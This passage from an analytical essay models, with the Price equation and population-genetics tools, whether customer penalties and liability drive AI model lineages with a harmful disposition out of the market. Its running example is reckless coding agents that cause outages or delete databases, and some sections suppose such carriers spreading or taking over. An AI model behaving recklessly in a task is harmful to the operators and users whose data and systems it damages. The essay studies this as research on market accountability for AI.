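| A fifth of A's work moves to C and D | −5 points | 0 | 45% |
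| A fifth of A's work moves to B | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Customers stay, but A moves a fifth of its work to a model without the disposition | 0 | −5 points | 45% |

If all four operators had run half of their work on carriers, Z would be the same for each of them and Cov(W, Z) would be zero. Customers could then drive A out of business without changing the carriers' share.

The same reasoning gives a formula for θ. Suppose the blamed operator ran a share s of its work on the responsible lineage, and that its departing customers join operators that run a share r of theirs on it. For each unit of work the operator loses, the lineage loses s and gets r back. If the operator also reacts by moving h units of its remaining work to other lineages, then

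θ = s − r + h.

If an operator relies on one lineage (s = 1) and its customers all move to operators that don't use it (r = 0), the whole penalty reaches the model. If they all move to another operator on the same model (r = 1), none of it does unless the original operator changes models. The share that reaches the model equals the break-even value of 0.2 when, for instance, an operator runs 60% of its work on the lineage, its customers move to operators that run 40% on it, and the operator keeps its mix of models.

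The formula for θ follows one lineage, whereas the two-level equation follows carriers as a group, so they can give different results. In the second row of the table, for example, B might use a different carrier from A. A's lineage then bears the full penalty, but the disposition does not become less common because another carrier takes over the work.

Selection within operators can also oppose selection among them. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* describes a simulation in which selection within colonies tended to work against altruists, so they persisted only if selection among colonies favored them. The reverse could happen to a reckless coding agent. It could gain work within each company because it finishes sooner, while the companies that rely on it most have more outages and lose customers to competitors.

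A negative covariance among operators doesn't prove that blaming operators caused it. As *Beyond formal equivalence* points out, differences between groups can result partly from selection on the individuals inside them. Customers may leave an operator because they distrust its model, which is direct attribution, or because its support is poor.

Carriers can also gain share for reasons unrelated to the disposition, as the fast models did in the eight-lineage market. If operator A grows by 10% because it has the best sales team, the carriers' share rises from 50% to 51.2%. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) calls the biological equivalent a class effect and separates it from natural selection.

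### How tied operators are to one model

There is some reason to expect low pass-through among coding tools. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps buy access to models from many developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second in both. A customer who left Cline for Roo Code in April 2025 would have found much the same models there, so s and r were probably close and θ close to zero.

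Individual companies seem to concentrate more. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined companies' use of models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In mid-2025, slightly more than half used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest put over 90% of their work on one. Concentration by lineage may be even higher, since OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in that period and a company with two models may have had two of OpenAI's.

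Surveys of large companies suggest more variety. *Andreessen Horowitz Survey on Enterprise AI*, a venture capital firm's survey of 100 technology leaders at some of the world's largest companies, reports that more than 80% of the companies use several models. These findings are compatible, because a company can have contracts with three developers and send nearly all its work to one of them. How much of a penalty reaches the model depends more on how much work the company sends to each developer than on how many contracts it has.

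Although high concentration in one operator raises s, r also rises when the market is highly concentrated. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports from the same survey that 78% of companies use OpenAI's models in production and 44% use Anthropic's. A customer who leaves one OpenAI-based supplier is therefore quite likely to move to another.

Demirer and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The estimate assumes that every operator uses a single lineage, that failures occur in proportion to use, and that departing customers choose new operators in proportion to size. The average r is then the index divided by 10,000, because that is the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of work run on the same lineage. On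 OpenRouter, they found values between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, which would make θ between 0.5 and 0.7. The index approached 8,000 for translation, so θ would be only about 0.2, the break-even value in the example.

These estimates treat all of a developer's models as one lineage and leave out switching by operators (h). They are probably too high for apps like Cline, which mix models. OpenRouter is also only part of the market.

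### Whether operators switch after a failure

Operators do change models. Dataiku's *AI Switching Problem* reports that 55% of chief information officers had switched at least once, mainly to cut costs. In an older survey by the investor Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes, organisations most often cited security and safety (46%) as a reason for moving to a new model, followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). "Security and safety" could easily mean the protection of company data rather than a model's behaviour, and neither survey asked what companies did after losing customers. Dataiku sells software for managing AI models, so it has an interest in making switching look common.

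Many switches are between models in the same lineage. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. If a disposition passes from one version to the next, an operator that replaces a model with its successor has not penalised the lineage. Only switches to another lineage count towards h.

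Technical dependence makes such moves harder. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that developers often build applications around one model's quirks, which makes them hard to move to another model. This lock-in has opposite effects on pass-through. It lowers h, because an operator in trouble keeps its model, but it raises s, because all the operator's work is on that model, so use of the model falls when the operator loses business. Lock-in therefore reduces pass-through most when competing operators are locked into the same model.

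Individual users face fewer obstacles to switching. Of 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% used at least two AI assistants and 52.9% at least three, though the sample was unusually tech-savvy. About 31% of the Claude users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. But easy switching only helps if something prompts users to switch. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers for filing a brief with AI-invented citations, and Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing* notes that no lawsuit against the vendor followed. If clients had then left for another law firm that used the same chatbot, its developer would have lost no business.

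### Contracts that leave the loss with operators

An operator could also pass a penalty to the developer by making it pay for the damage, but standard contracts mostly prevent this. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently shift responsibility for correctness and legal compliance onto users. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid. Cursor's terms require users to defend its maker, Anysphere, against claims that arise from unauthorised use, legal violations or content they submit. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over outputs, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

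The pattern extends beyond coding. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, a 2026 analysis of generative AI services, found that all the terms it examined made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's requirements. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 33% of AI vendors offer indemnification, a promise to cover certain claims against the customer, based on data from the contract-rating company TermScout. That promise may not help much after a deleted database, because the standard indemnity described in the law firm Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* covers other people's intellectual property claims. Honigman concludes that the business deploying the AI has to absorb losses from technology over which it has the least control.

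*AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests a more even split, with liability allocated according to who controlled the conduct that caused the loss. It objects both to blanket disclaimers by vendors and to contracts that would make vendors liable for decisions they cannot control.

One-sided contracts stop customers from recovering their losses from the developer, but they don't stop customers from leaving. They may increase h, because an operator that cannot recover its losses has a stronger reason to avoid a dangerous model, provided it can tell which models are dangerous and has a safer one to move to.

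### A model of liability that falls only on the physician

In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) work out what a developer does when the law puts all the liability on the professional who uses its product. They consider a 2024 American rule that bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. The rule applies to developers only if they are themselves covered providers.

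In the model, one AI firm serves one physician, who chooses between two treatments for each patient. The firm first decides how accurate its tool will be for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Extra accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group because data on it are scarcer. The physician, who knows the tool's accuracy for both groups, then decides for each patient whether to consult it, and the firm earns a fixed fee each time she does. If the tool is less accurate for disadvantaged patients and she follows a wrong recommendation for one of them, she bears a liability cost. By assumption, this cost disappears when accuracy is equal, and the model leaves out ordinary malpractice claims.

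At any fixed level of accuracy, more liability makes the physician consult the tool for fewer disadvantaged patients. The firm loses fees and responds by raising accuracy for that group, which restores some use. Once liability passes a threshold, the firm switches to a design that is equally accurate for everyone. Depending on the costs and the fee, use for disadvantaged patients may fall until the switch, start recovering before it, or rise from the start.

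Illustrative numbers in their formulas show the mechanism. Let the groups be equally large, let accuracy be twice as costly to improve for disadvantaged patients, and measure liability as a percentage of the value of a correct treatment, after weighting it by how much the physician cares about it. (The fee is 0.4 times the cost coefficient for the advantaged group, and the net cost of consulting the tool is 5% of the value of a correct treatment.)

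| Liability | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | Use, advantaged | Use, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Just below the threshold, about 12% | 90% | 72% | 70% | 28% |
| Above the threshold | 77% | 77% | 43% | 43% |

If the firm had left accuracy at 70%, use for disadvantaged patients would have fallen to 23% at the threshold instead of 28%. So a penalty that legally falls on the operator still reaches the developer, first through lost use and then through a change in the product. In the Price equation, the lost use belongs to the selection term and the redesign to the transmission term. The redesign also makes the tool much less accurate for advantaged patients. Luan and colleagues show that requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off.

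The main pattern still holds when the firm sets its own price and patients pay it. As liability rises from a low level, the firm cuts its fee, so it bears part of the penalty as lower revenue per use. A measure of pass-through based only on market share would miss that part.

The model probably overstates how well liability on operators would discipline AI developers in general. Its physician knows exactly how accurate the tool is, whereas Cursor or PocketOS may be unable to tell whether a deletion came from the AI model, the permissions or bad luck. But the model also has no rival AI firm, so a physician who avoids the tool falls back on her own judgement. If she could switch to a safer competitor, the first firm would lose more use.

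Lost use can also make a model worse. Luan and colleagues suggest that if physicians stop consulting a tool for disadvantaged patients, those patients may become scarcer in the data that later versions learn from, which would make those versions even less accurate for them. Selection would then reduce the model's share while the transmission term strengthened the flaw that customers were penalising.

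## Does random noise weaken selection in the same way?

Customers who mistakenly dismiss a failure as a freak accident penalise nobody, which lowers the attribution rate, a. Other kinds of luck affect lineages whether or not they have the harmful disposition. For example, one developer signs a huge customer, another runs short of chips, and a third cuts its prices. In the calculations below, luck means every difference in fitness between lineages that is unrelated to the disposition, including differences in developers' skill. Luck in this sense barely changes the average strength of selection, but it makes results erratic and can hide selection for decades in a market with few lineages.

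### Lost penalties and luck

Biologists similarly distinguish selection from drift, which is random change in how common a trait is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates drift with someone drawing coloured balls from an urn blindfolded, so that colour doesn't affect which balls are picked. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not. The entry also describes the philosopher Roberta Millstein's proposal to classify such processes by their causes rather than their results. On her account, a process is selection if heritable differences affect who reproduces, and drift if they don't.

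By that standard, a rival's price cut is luck, because it would have happened regardless of which lineages were reckless. A database deletion caused by a reckless disposition is not luck, and customers who mistake it for luck break the link between the disposition and fitness.

To include luck in the formula, add a term ε to each lineage's fitness:

w = 1 + bz − aλcz + ε.

Suppose that ε averages zero and does not depend on z. Then

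Cov(w, z) = (b − aλc) Var(z) + Cov(ε, z),

and the last covariance is zero on average. A lower attribution rate changes the first term in every quarter. Luck adds the second term, which is positive in some quarters and negative in others. Suppose that a = 1 in the eight-lineage market, and that the four carriers happen to have better luck than the rest by an average of 0.04. They then outgrow the other lineages by 0.01 instead of falling behind by 0.03, and the disposition spreads for that quarter.

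Klug and Stone (2021) give an example from mating in *More than just noise*. Five males compete for five females, who each mate once, and only two males have the trait needed to attract a mate. If fractions of a mate were possible, those two would get 2.5 each. Average success is one mate, so the selection differential is 5/5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and the variance in relative success is (2.5² + 2.5²)/5 − 1 = 1.5. Since mates come in whole numbers, one male gets three and the other gets two. The differential is still 0.6, but the variance rises to (3² + 2²)/5 − 1 = 1.6.

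The differential cannot change in this example because chance only moves a mate between two males with the same trait. In a market, chance can also move customers from carriers to other lineages. If one of the five females had mated with a male who lacked the trait, the differential would have been 0.4. Chance can therefore change the realised differential without changing the expected one.

Random noise also slightly changes the expected differential. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, treats fitness as random and finds that populations tend to move towards types whose fitness varies less. A volatile type raises mean fitness when it does well, which limits its gain in share, and lowers the mean when it does badly, which magnifies its loss. Carriers are the volatile type here, because their penalties are rare and large. With eight lineages and perfect attribution,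 the basic formula predicts a fall of 0.76 points, while the exact figure is 0.84, and this effect explains most of the difference. It also lowers the break-even attribution rate from 0.4 to about 0.38. Luck that is equally variable for every lineage matters far less. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it changes the expected fall by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

### The opportunity for selection

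The variance that Klug and Stone calculate is called the opportunity for selection, I. It equals the variance in fitness divided by the square of mean fitness. Shuster, Pyzyna and colleagues (2018), in *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides*, use it to estimate how strongly pest control could select for resistance, and describe it as an upper limit on how far selection can move any trait. The limit follows from the definition of a correlation, r:

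S = r × (standard deviation of z) × √I.

Since r lies between −1 and 1, S cannot exceed the trait's standard deviation times √I. In the mating example with fractional mates, this limit is 0.49 × 1.22 = 0.6, and S reaches it. Whole-number mating raises the limit to 0.62 but does not raise S.

Suppose luck in the eight-lineage market has a standard deviation of 0.1 per lineage per quarter. With perfect attribution, I is then about 0.022, and selection could lower the carriers' share by at most 7.4 percentage points in a quarter. The expected fall is about a tenth of that. The average difference between carriers and other lineages accounts for about 1% of the variance in growth, and the rest comes from luck and the timing of penalties.

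Large swings in market share are therefore poor evidence that a market is selecting against harmful models. Measuring selection on a particular trait has the opposite weakness. It covers only the traits that somebody has measured, as *The repeatable opportunity for selection differs between pre‐ and postcopulatory fitness components* points out. For AI models, somebody has to identify which lineages carry the disposition before market data can show whether it loses them customers.

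### How long selection takes to stand out from luck

Let d be the expected difference in fitness between carriers and other lineages, b − aλc, and let V be the variance of the difference that actually occurs in a quarter. Suppose that d and V stay constant and that quarters are independent. After T quarters, the differences add up to Td on average. Their variances also add, so the standard deviation of the total is √(TV). Selection stands out from luck, by a common convention, when the expected total is two standard deviations from zero:

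T|d| = 2√(TV).

Squaring both sides and dividing by Td² gives

T = 4V/d².

Luck with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01. Carriers' fitness also varies because each loses c with probability aλ and otherwise loses nothing, which adds a variance of c²aλ(1 − aλ). Averaging over four independent lineages divides the variance by four, and the variances of the two averages add:

V = [0.01 + c²aλ(1 − aλ)]/4 + 0.01/4.

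With perfect attribution, the penalty's own variance is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0225. This gives V = 0.0325/4 + 0.01/4 = 0.010625, so T = 4 × 0.010625/0.03², or about 47 quarters.

At a = 0.6, the penalty's variance is 0.25 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0141, so V = 0.0241/4 + 0.01/4 = 0.008525 and T = 4 × 0.008525/0.01² = 341 quarters.

| Attribution rate, a | Expected difference, d | Variance, V | Quarters to stand out, T | Years |
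|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.0106 | 47 | 12 |
| 0.8 | −0.02 | 0.0096 | 96 | 24 |
| 0.6 | −0.01 | 0.0085 | 341 | 85 |
| 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.0080 | 1,275 | 319 |

Because the formula squares d, misattribution lengthens the wait much more than it weakens selection. Cutting a from 1 to 0.6 reduces net selection to a third of its value and makes T about seven times as long. T would be nine times as long if V did not also fall. With perfect attribution, doubling the standard deviation of luck raises T to only 114 quarters.

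Even without luck, the wait at a = 1 would be 25 quarters, because the four carriers together fail only once every two and a half quarters. The wait also depends on how often carriers fail and how much they lose each time, even when the expected penalty stays at 0.05 per quarter. If they failed in half of all quarters and lost 0.1 each time, T would fall from 47 to 25. If they failed once in 16 quarters and lost 0.8, T would be 64. For the same expected penalty, markets therefore take longest to reveal dispositions that cause rare but large losses.

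Two standard deviations still leaves about a 2% chance that carriers have grown faster than the others after T quarters. An analyst who requires a two-standard-deviation result before believing in selection has only an even chance of seeing one by then, and would need about twice as long for an 80% chance. After five years, the chance that carriers have grown faster is about 10% at a = 1 and 31% at a = 0.6.

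The calculation assumes that shares stay near their starting values, which is a rough approximation over such long periods. If fitnesses stayed constant, the carriers' share would fall from 50% to about 19% after 47 quarters at a = 1, and to about 3% after 341 quarters at a = 0.6. The formula still works if an analyst compares the growth of individual lineages and weights them equally. Anyone who watches only the carriers' total share will probably wait longer, because luck makes some lineages much bigger than others, and the total then depends mostly on how the biggest ones do.

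The assumption that luck is independent between quarters is also generous, because a model that is cheap this quarter will probably be cheap next quarter too. If each lineage's luck has a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive quarters, it contributes about three times as much variance in the long run, and T rises to 92 quarters even with perfect attribution.

Researchers use similar reasoning to look for selection in culture. *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* describes the frequency increment test, which rescales the changes in a variant's frequency and applies a t-test to their average. The expected average is zero under drift alone, but not under selection. In the market example, T is the point at which the expected t-value reaches 2. A positive result shows that something favours a variant but does not identify the cause.

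### Drift and effective population size

With perfect attribution, the carriers' share falls by 0.76 points in an average quarter, but the standard deviation of the change is about 2.6 points. If luck follows a normal distribution, carriers gain share in about 42% of quarters. At a = 0.6, they gain share in 49%, so a single quarter's results provide almost no evidence.

Biologists summarise the strength of drift with the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of an idealised population that would fluctuate as much as the real one. In the standard model, each member of the next generation copies a parent drawn at random, with fitter parents more likely to be drawn. Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection*, a blog essay on population genetics, gives the variance of the resulting change as Var(z)/Nₑ. Its rule of thumb is that selection dominates when Nₑ times the fitness difference is well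 above 1, and drift dominates when it is well below 1.

Nₑ is much larger than the market's eight lineages, because an AI lineage rarely disappears or triples in size within a quarter, whereas in the idealised population many members leave no offspring and others leave several. Setting Nₑ at eight would give a product of 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 and wrongly suggest that selection is powerless. Matching the variances gives an Nₑ of about 365 at a = 1 and 465 at a = 0.6. The products are then 11 and 4.6, so selection should eventually outweigh the noise, although it may take a very long time. These estimates are a rough guide, because Nₑ changes as the market does.

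These results also depend on the amount of luck, and a standard deviation of 0.1 may be too low. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market for large language models within 18 months. Even from a starting share of 1%, its share would have had to grow by about 53% every quarter. With a standard deviation of 0.3, T rises to 225 quarters at a = 1 and more than 1,900 at a = 0.6. At a = 0.6, Nₑ times the fitness difference is about 0.8, so drift is roughly as strong as selection.

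Drift can also end selection by removing one type of lineage. Suppose that every lineage has a 5% chance each year of leaving the market for reasons unrelated to the disposition, and that nobody replaces it. If four lineages lack the disposition, the chance that all four are gone within ten years is under 3%. If only two lack it, the chance is 16%. Customers then have no safer model to choose. Drift could instead remove the last lineages with the disposition. According to the essay, a trait with no effect on fitness has a chance of eventually taking over the whole population equal to its current frequency. A disposition at the break-even attribution rate with half the market would therefore have roughly an even chance of taking over, unless developers retrained their models or new ones entered.

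Chance does not always matter more in small populations. In Klug and Stone's simulations, population size did not affect how much chance mattered when half of all males had the preferred trait. When exactly three males had it, chance accounted for more of the variation in the smaller population. This was partly because three males made up a smaller fraction of the larger population, which made selection stronger there.

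### A market with few frontier developers

Real markets have lineages of unequal size. If lineage i has share qᵢ and luck has the same variance, σ², for every lineage, then luck contributes σ² Σqᵢ² to the variance of mean fitness. The sum Σqᵢ² is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000, so an unequal market averages out luck about as well as a market of N equal lineages, where N is 10,000 divided by the index.

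Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of 1,149 for model use on OpenRouter in July 2026, where the largest provider had 19%. This is equivalent to 8.7 equal providers, close to the eight in the running example. The true number of equivalent providers may be a little lower, because the calculation treats the smallest providers' share as split among infinitely many firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds more concentration. Its index for early 2026 is 2,086, equivalent to 4.8 equal firms, and the four largest firms hold 81% of the market.

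The next table applies both estimates to the running example. It treats each provider as one lineage, splits the market evenly between carriers and others, and assumes that both halves are equally concentrated.

| Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal lineages | T at a = 1, in quarters | T at a = 0.6, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,086 | 4.8 | 79 | 569 |
| 1,250 (running example) | 8 | 47 | 341 |
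| 1,149 | 8.7 | 43 | 313 |

Competition between developers has helped. The index in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* was 4,558 at the start of 2023, equivalent to 2.2 firms. At that level, T would be 172 quarters with perfect attribution. But even on the more favourable estimate, selection against the disposition would take about 11 years to stand out from random noise, and few AI companies have existed in their present form that long. With so few lineages, the fate of a disposition may depend mostly on whether the company with the best chips or the lowest prices happens to have it.

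### Whether operators and model versions add to the population

Far more organisations use or adapt models than develop them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of AI organisations from public documents. The part of the network that covers models has 1,204 companies, but the top tenth hold about 85% of the recorded ties, which makes the network as concentrated as one with 27.6 equal companies. With that number, T would be only 14 quarters at a = 1. However, Cen and colleagues count relationships between companies rather than use, and they expect weighting by revenue to show more concentration. A more basic problem is that companies using the same model share its good or bad luck.

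Suppose that half the variance of a lineage's luck comes from events that affect all its users, such as a price rise, and half from events at individual operators. If 100 equal operators use each lineage, instead of one, the operators' own luck almost averages out. Price rises do not. What happens to T also depends on who reacts to a failure:

- If every failure becomes a scandal that costs the whole lineage half its use, T falls only from 47 quarters to 36.
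- If operators fail independently and each reacts only to its own failures, the penalties average out as well, and T falls to about 11.

Adding still more operators would hardly shorten the wait, because luck that affects the whole lineage would remain.

Different versions of a model add even less if they share a disposition and are affected by the same chance events. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that demand for openly available models was about as concentrated as if it were split equally among five families, even though several versions remained in use at once. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) measured concentration on OpenRouter separately for developers and for individual models. The developer-level figure is usually the better guide to drift. For example, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took most of its use from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both versions' shares changed sharply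 while the lineage's share barely moved.

Luck can also affect all carriers together. If they are all coding agents, a boom in demand for coding will help every one of them. Rice shows that when members of a type share their luck, the effects of that luck no longer fade as the population grows. If the four carriers all have the same luck each quarter, and the other four lineages share luck of their own, T rises from 47 quarters to 114, even with perfect attribution.

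Versions matter more when they differ in the disposition itself. If a developer sells both a reckless coding agent and a cautious one, customers can switch away from the reckless one more easily because they don't have to leave the developer. Much of the same luck also affects both versions, so a difference in their growth is easier to attribute to how they behave.

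## How strong must attribution be for market selection to work?

Luck can hide selection for decades, but only if there is some selection to hide. In the eight-lineage market there is none when customers trace 40% of the damage to the right model. That figure is the disposition's private advantage divided by its expected penalty, or 0.02/0.05. In general, b − aλc has to be negative, which means that

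a > b/(λc).

The right-hand side is the break-even attribution rate, a*. If some penalties reach the model indirectly or fall on rivals, effective attribution must exceed a*.

### Common and rare failures

In the next table, the penalty stays at half of a lineage's baseline use while the other two quantities vary. "None" means the disposition spreads even if customers trace every failure.

| Failures caused by the disposition | a* if b = 0.005 | a* if b = 0.02 | a* if b = 0.05 |
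|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 quarters | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| One in 10 quarters | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| One in 20 quarters | 0.2 | 0.8 | None |
| One in 50 quarters | 0.5 | None | None |
| One in 100 quarters | 1 | None | None |

So no single attribution rate is high enough for every disposition. If a disposition makes a coding agent cause an expensive outage every six months, customers can blame the wrong cause for most of the outages and still drive the disposition out of the market. But a disposition that causes one every 25 years will usually spread even if customers identify the cause every time.

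The failure rate λ is measured for a whole lineage, not for a single task. A lineage that performs a billion tasks in a quarter, each with a one in ten billion chance of disaster, has a λ of about 0.1. A failure that seems extremely unlikely to any one user can therefore be common enough for selection to act on. The "None" entries describe failures that are rare even across all of a model's users combined.

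Halving b lowers the threshold as much as doubling the penalty does. If the developers of careful models identified and removed pointless requests for permission, those models would lose fewer customers to reckless ones. In the running example, cutting b from 0.02 to 0.01 would lower a* to 0.2 with no improvement in attribution.

### How much decline counts as success

Any attribution rate above a* makes the disposition decline on average, but that is a weak standard. At a = 0.41, the carriers' share falls by only about 0.01 percentage points in a quarter. A buyer or regulator would probably want the share to fall before the failures have done most of their damage, and then to stay low.

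The rate needed to meet a deadline follows from the carriers' odds, p/(1 − p), which constant fitnesses multiply by 1 + b − aλc every quarter. To divide the odds by k within T quarters, the attribution rate must be at least

a = (b + 1 − k^(−1/T))/(λc).

A fall in market share from 50% to a third halves the odds, so k = 2. A fall from 50% to 10% divides the odds by nine, so k = 9.

| Goal in the running example | Attribution rate needed |
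|---|---|
| Carriers' share falls at all | Above 0.4 |
| From 50% to a third within ten years | 0.74 |
| From 50% to 10% within 20 years | 0.94 |
| From 50% to a third within five years | 1.08, which is impossible |

These rates describe the expected path, so luck could still delay the result. For carriers to fall from 50% to 10% in five years, the expected penalty would have to be about 0.124 per quarter. Customers would have to trace a failure to each carrier about once a year and halve their use of it each time, so selection this fast requires many visible failures.

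### When training brings the disposition back

Selection also has to keep up with new carriers. Training a careful model to finish more tasks may make it reckless, and so may training it on the outputs of a model that already has the disposition. Suppose that each quarter a fraction m of careful lineages, weighted by use, acquires the disposition in one of these ways, and that no carrier loses it.

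Let s = aλc − b be the net fitness disadvantage of carriers. The selection term of the Price equation is then −sp(1 − p)/w̄. In the transmission term, only careful lineages change, each by +1, so the term is m(1 − p)/w̄. The two cancel when sp = m, and the carriers' share settles at

m/(aλc − b).

Population geneticists call this mutation-selection balance. It holds as long as s is greater than m. Otherwise, training creates carriers at least as fast as customers abandon them, and carriers eventually take over the whole market.

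| Attribution rate, a | Net disadvantage, s | Long-run share if m = 0.0001 | If m = 0.001 | If m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.42 | 0.001 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Reintroduction at m = 0.001 only slightly raises the attribution rate needed to avoid a takeover, from 0.4 to (b + m)/(λc) = 0.42. It has a much larger effect on the rate needed to keep the disposition rare. Holding carriers to 5% of the market requires an attribution rate of 0.8, twice the break-even rate, and even perfect attribution cannot hold them below 3.3%.

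In a market of eight equal lineages, a share of 3.3% is best read as an average over a very long time, in which there are usually no carriers and occasionally one or two. It can't be the share at any one moment, because a single carrier already has 12.5%.

Developers may also remove the disposition for reasons unrelated to blame, such as their own safety testing. If they do so for 1% of carriers' use each quarter, with m still at 0.001, carriers settle at about 9% of AI work at the break-even attribution rate of 0.4, instead of taking over. With no attribution (a = 0), they settle at 53%. Even slow repair can therefore prevent a complete takeover without help from market selection, but at a = 0 most AI work still runs on reckless models.

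The balance formula also assumes that small carriers fail as often as large ones, which is doubtful because they do less work. If λ is proportional to a lineage's market share, a carrier that fails once in ten quarters with an eighth of the market would fail once in 125 quarters with 1% of it. A newcomer that small is rarely blamed for failures, so its private advantage lets it grow. With perfect attribution, it keeps growing until it has 5% of the market, where λ reaches 0.04 and the expected penalty equals b. At a = 0.6, it reaches 8.3%. Several such carriers could coexist, each too small to fail often enough for customers to drive it out of the market.

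### Raising the penalty to make up for missed failures

When wrongdoers often escape punishment, the standard remedy among lawyers and economists is to punish those who are caught more harshly. If a violation has a one in four chance of punishment, the penalty should be four times the harm. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea much of its modern prominence in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, apply the idea to damages beyond the victim's loss. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award such damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

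For AI lineages, the remedy would be to divide the penalty for each traced failure, c, by the probability of attribution, a. The expected penalty would then be aλ(c/a) = λc, the same as with perfect attribution. At a = 0.6, a traced failure would have to reduce a lineage's use by 83% of baseline instead of 50%, and the net effect would return from −0.01 to −0.03.

The larger penalty also makes results more erratic. Its variance in a quarter is

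(c/a)² × aλ(1 − aλ) = c²λ(1/a − λ),

which rises from 0.0225 at a = 1 to 0.0392 at a = 0.6. With the same amount of luck as before, selection would take about 66 quarters to stand out from noise, compared with 47 under perfect attribution and 341 at a = 0.6 with no multiplier. The extra noise is a fairly cheap price.

It is less clear who would apply the multiplier in a market, since nobody sets the number of customers who leave the way a judge sets damages. Some customers might apply it themselves. A customer who knows that 40% of failures go untraced should divide the number traced to a model by 0.6 to estimate how many it caused. But this requires knowing a, the share of failures that are traced, and the risk of false blame is a reason to lower the estimate.

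Even courts may do better with a different multiplier. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) examines penalty regimes in which dividing the harm by the probability of punishment generally doesn't give optimal deterrence. In one regime the best penalty is never higher than the result of that division, and in another it may be higher or lower. Polinsky and Shavell mention a separate reason for punitive damages, which is to take away socially illicit gains from malicious acts. The equivalent in the selection formula would be to reduce b, which would work even for failures that nobody traces.

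A lineage also cannot lose more than all of its use. A carrier has fitness 1 + b before any penalty, so the penalty c cannot exceed 1.02 in the running example. The full multiplier is therefore possible only if the attribution rate is at least 0.5/1.02, or about 0.49.

| Attribution rate, a | Penalty the multiplier calls for, c/a | Net effect with c = 0.5 | Net effect with multiplier, capped at total loss |
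|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0.49 | 1.02 | −0.0045 | −0.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | +0.005 | −0.011 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | +0.01 | −0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 5 | +0.015 | +0.0098 |

If customers completely boycotted a lineage after every traced failure, the break-even rate would fall from 0.4 to just under 0.2. Below that rate, punishing traced failures more harshly cannot make up for the missed ones. A court could order a developer to pay more than the lineage is worth, but the excess would come out of the developer's other assets. This might persuade the developer to retrain its models, an effect that belongs to the transmission term, but it could not reduce the lineage's share below zero.

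### Failures too rare for any penalty

The cap has an uncomfortable consequence for catastrophes. When each traced failure destroys the lineage, the break-even attribution rate is

b/[λ(1 + b)],

and it exceeds 1 if λ is below b/(1 + b). For small b this is roughly b itself. With b = 0.02 the limit is 0.0196, or one failure in 51 quarters. A carrier that fails less often than once in about 13 years has a higher expected fitness per quarter than a careful lineage, even if customers trace every failure and abandon the model entirely. Each of its good quarters adds only 2%, but there are enough of them to outweigh the one that ends it.

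The argument applies to averages over a single quarter, which can mislead when losses are large. For example, a carrier's use might grow by 2% in 99 quarters out of 100 and fall by 90% in the other one. Its average fitness is 0.99 × 1.02 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.011, so it seems to be gaining. But growth compounds, and after 100 quarters with one failure the carrier has 1.02⁹⁹ × 0.1 = 0.71 times the use it started with.

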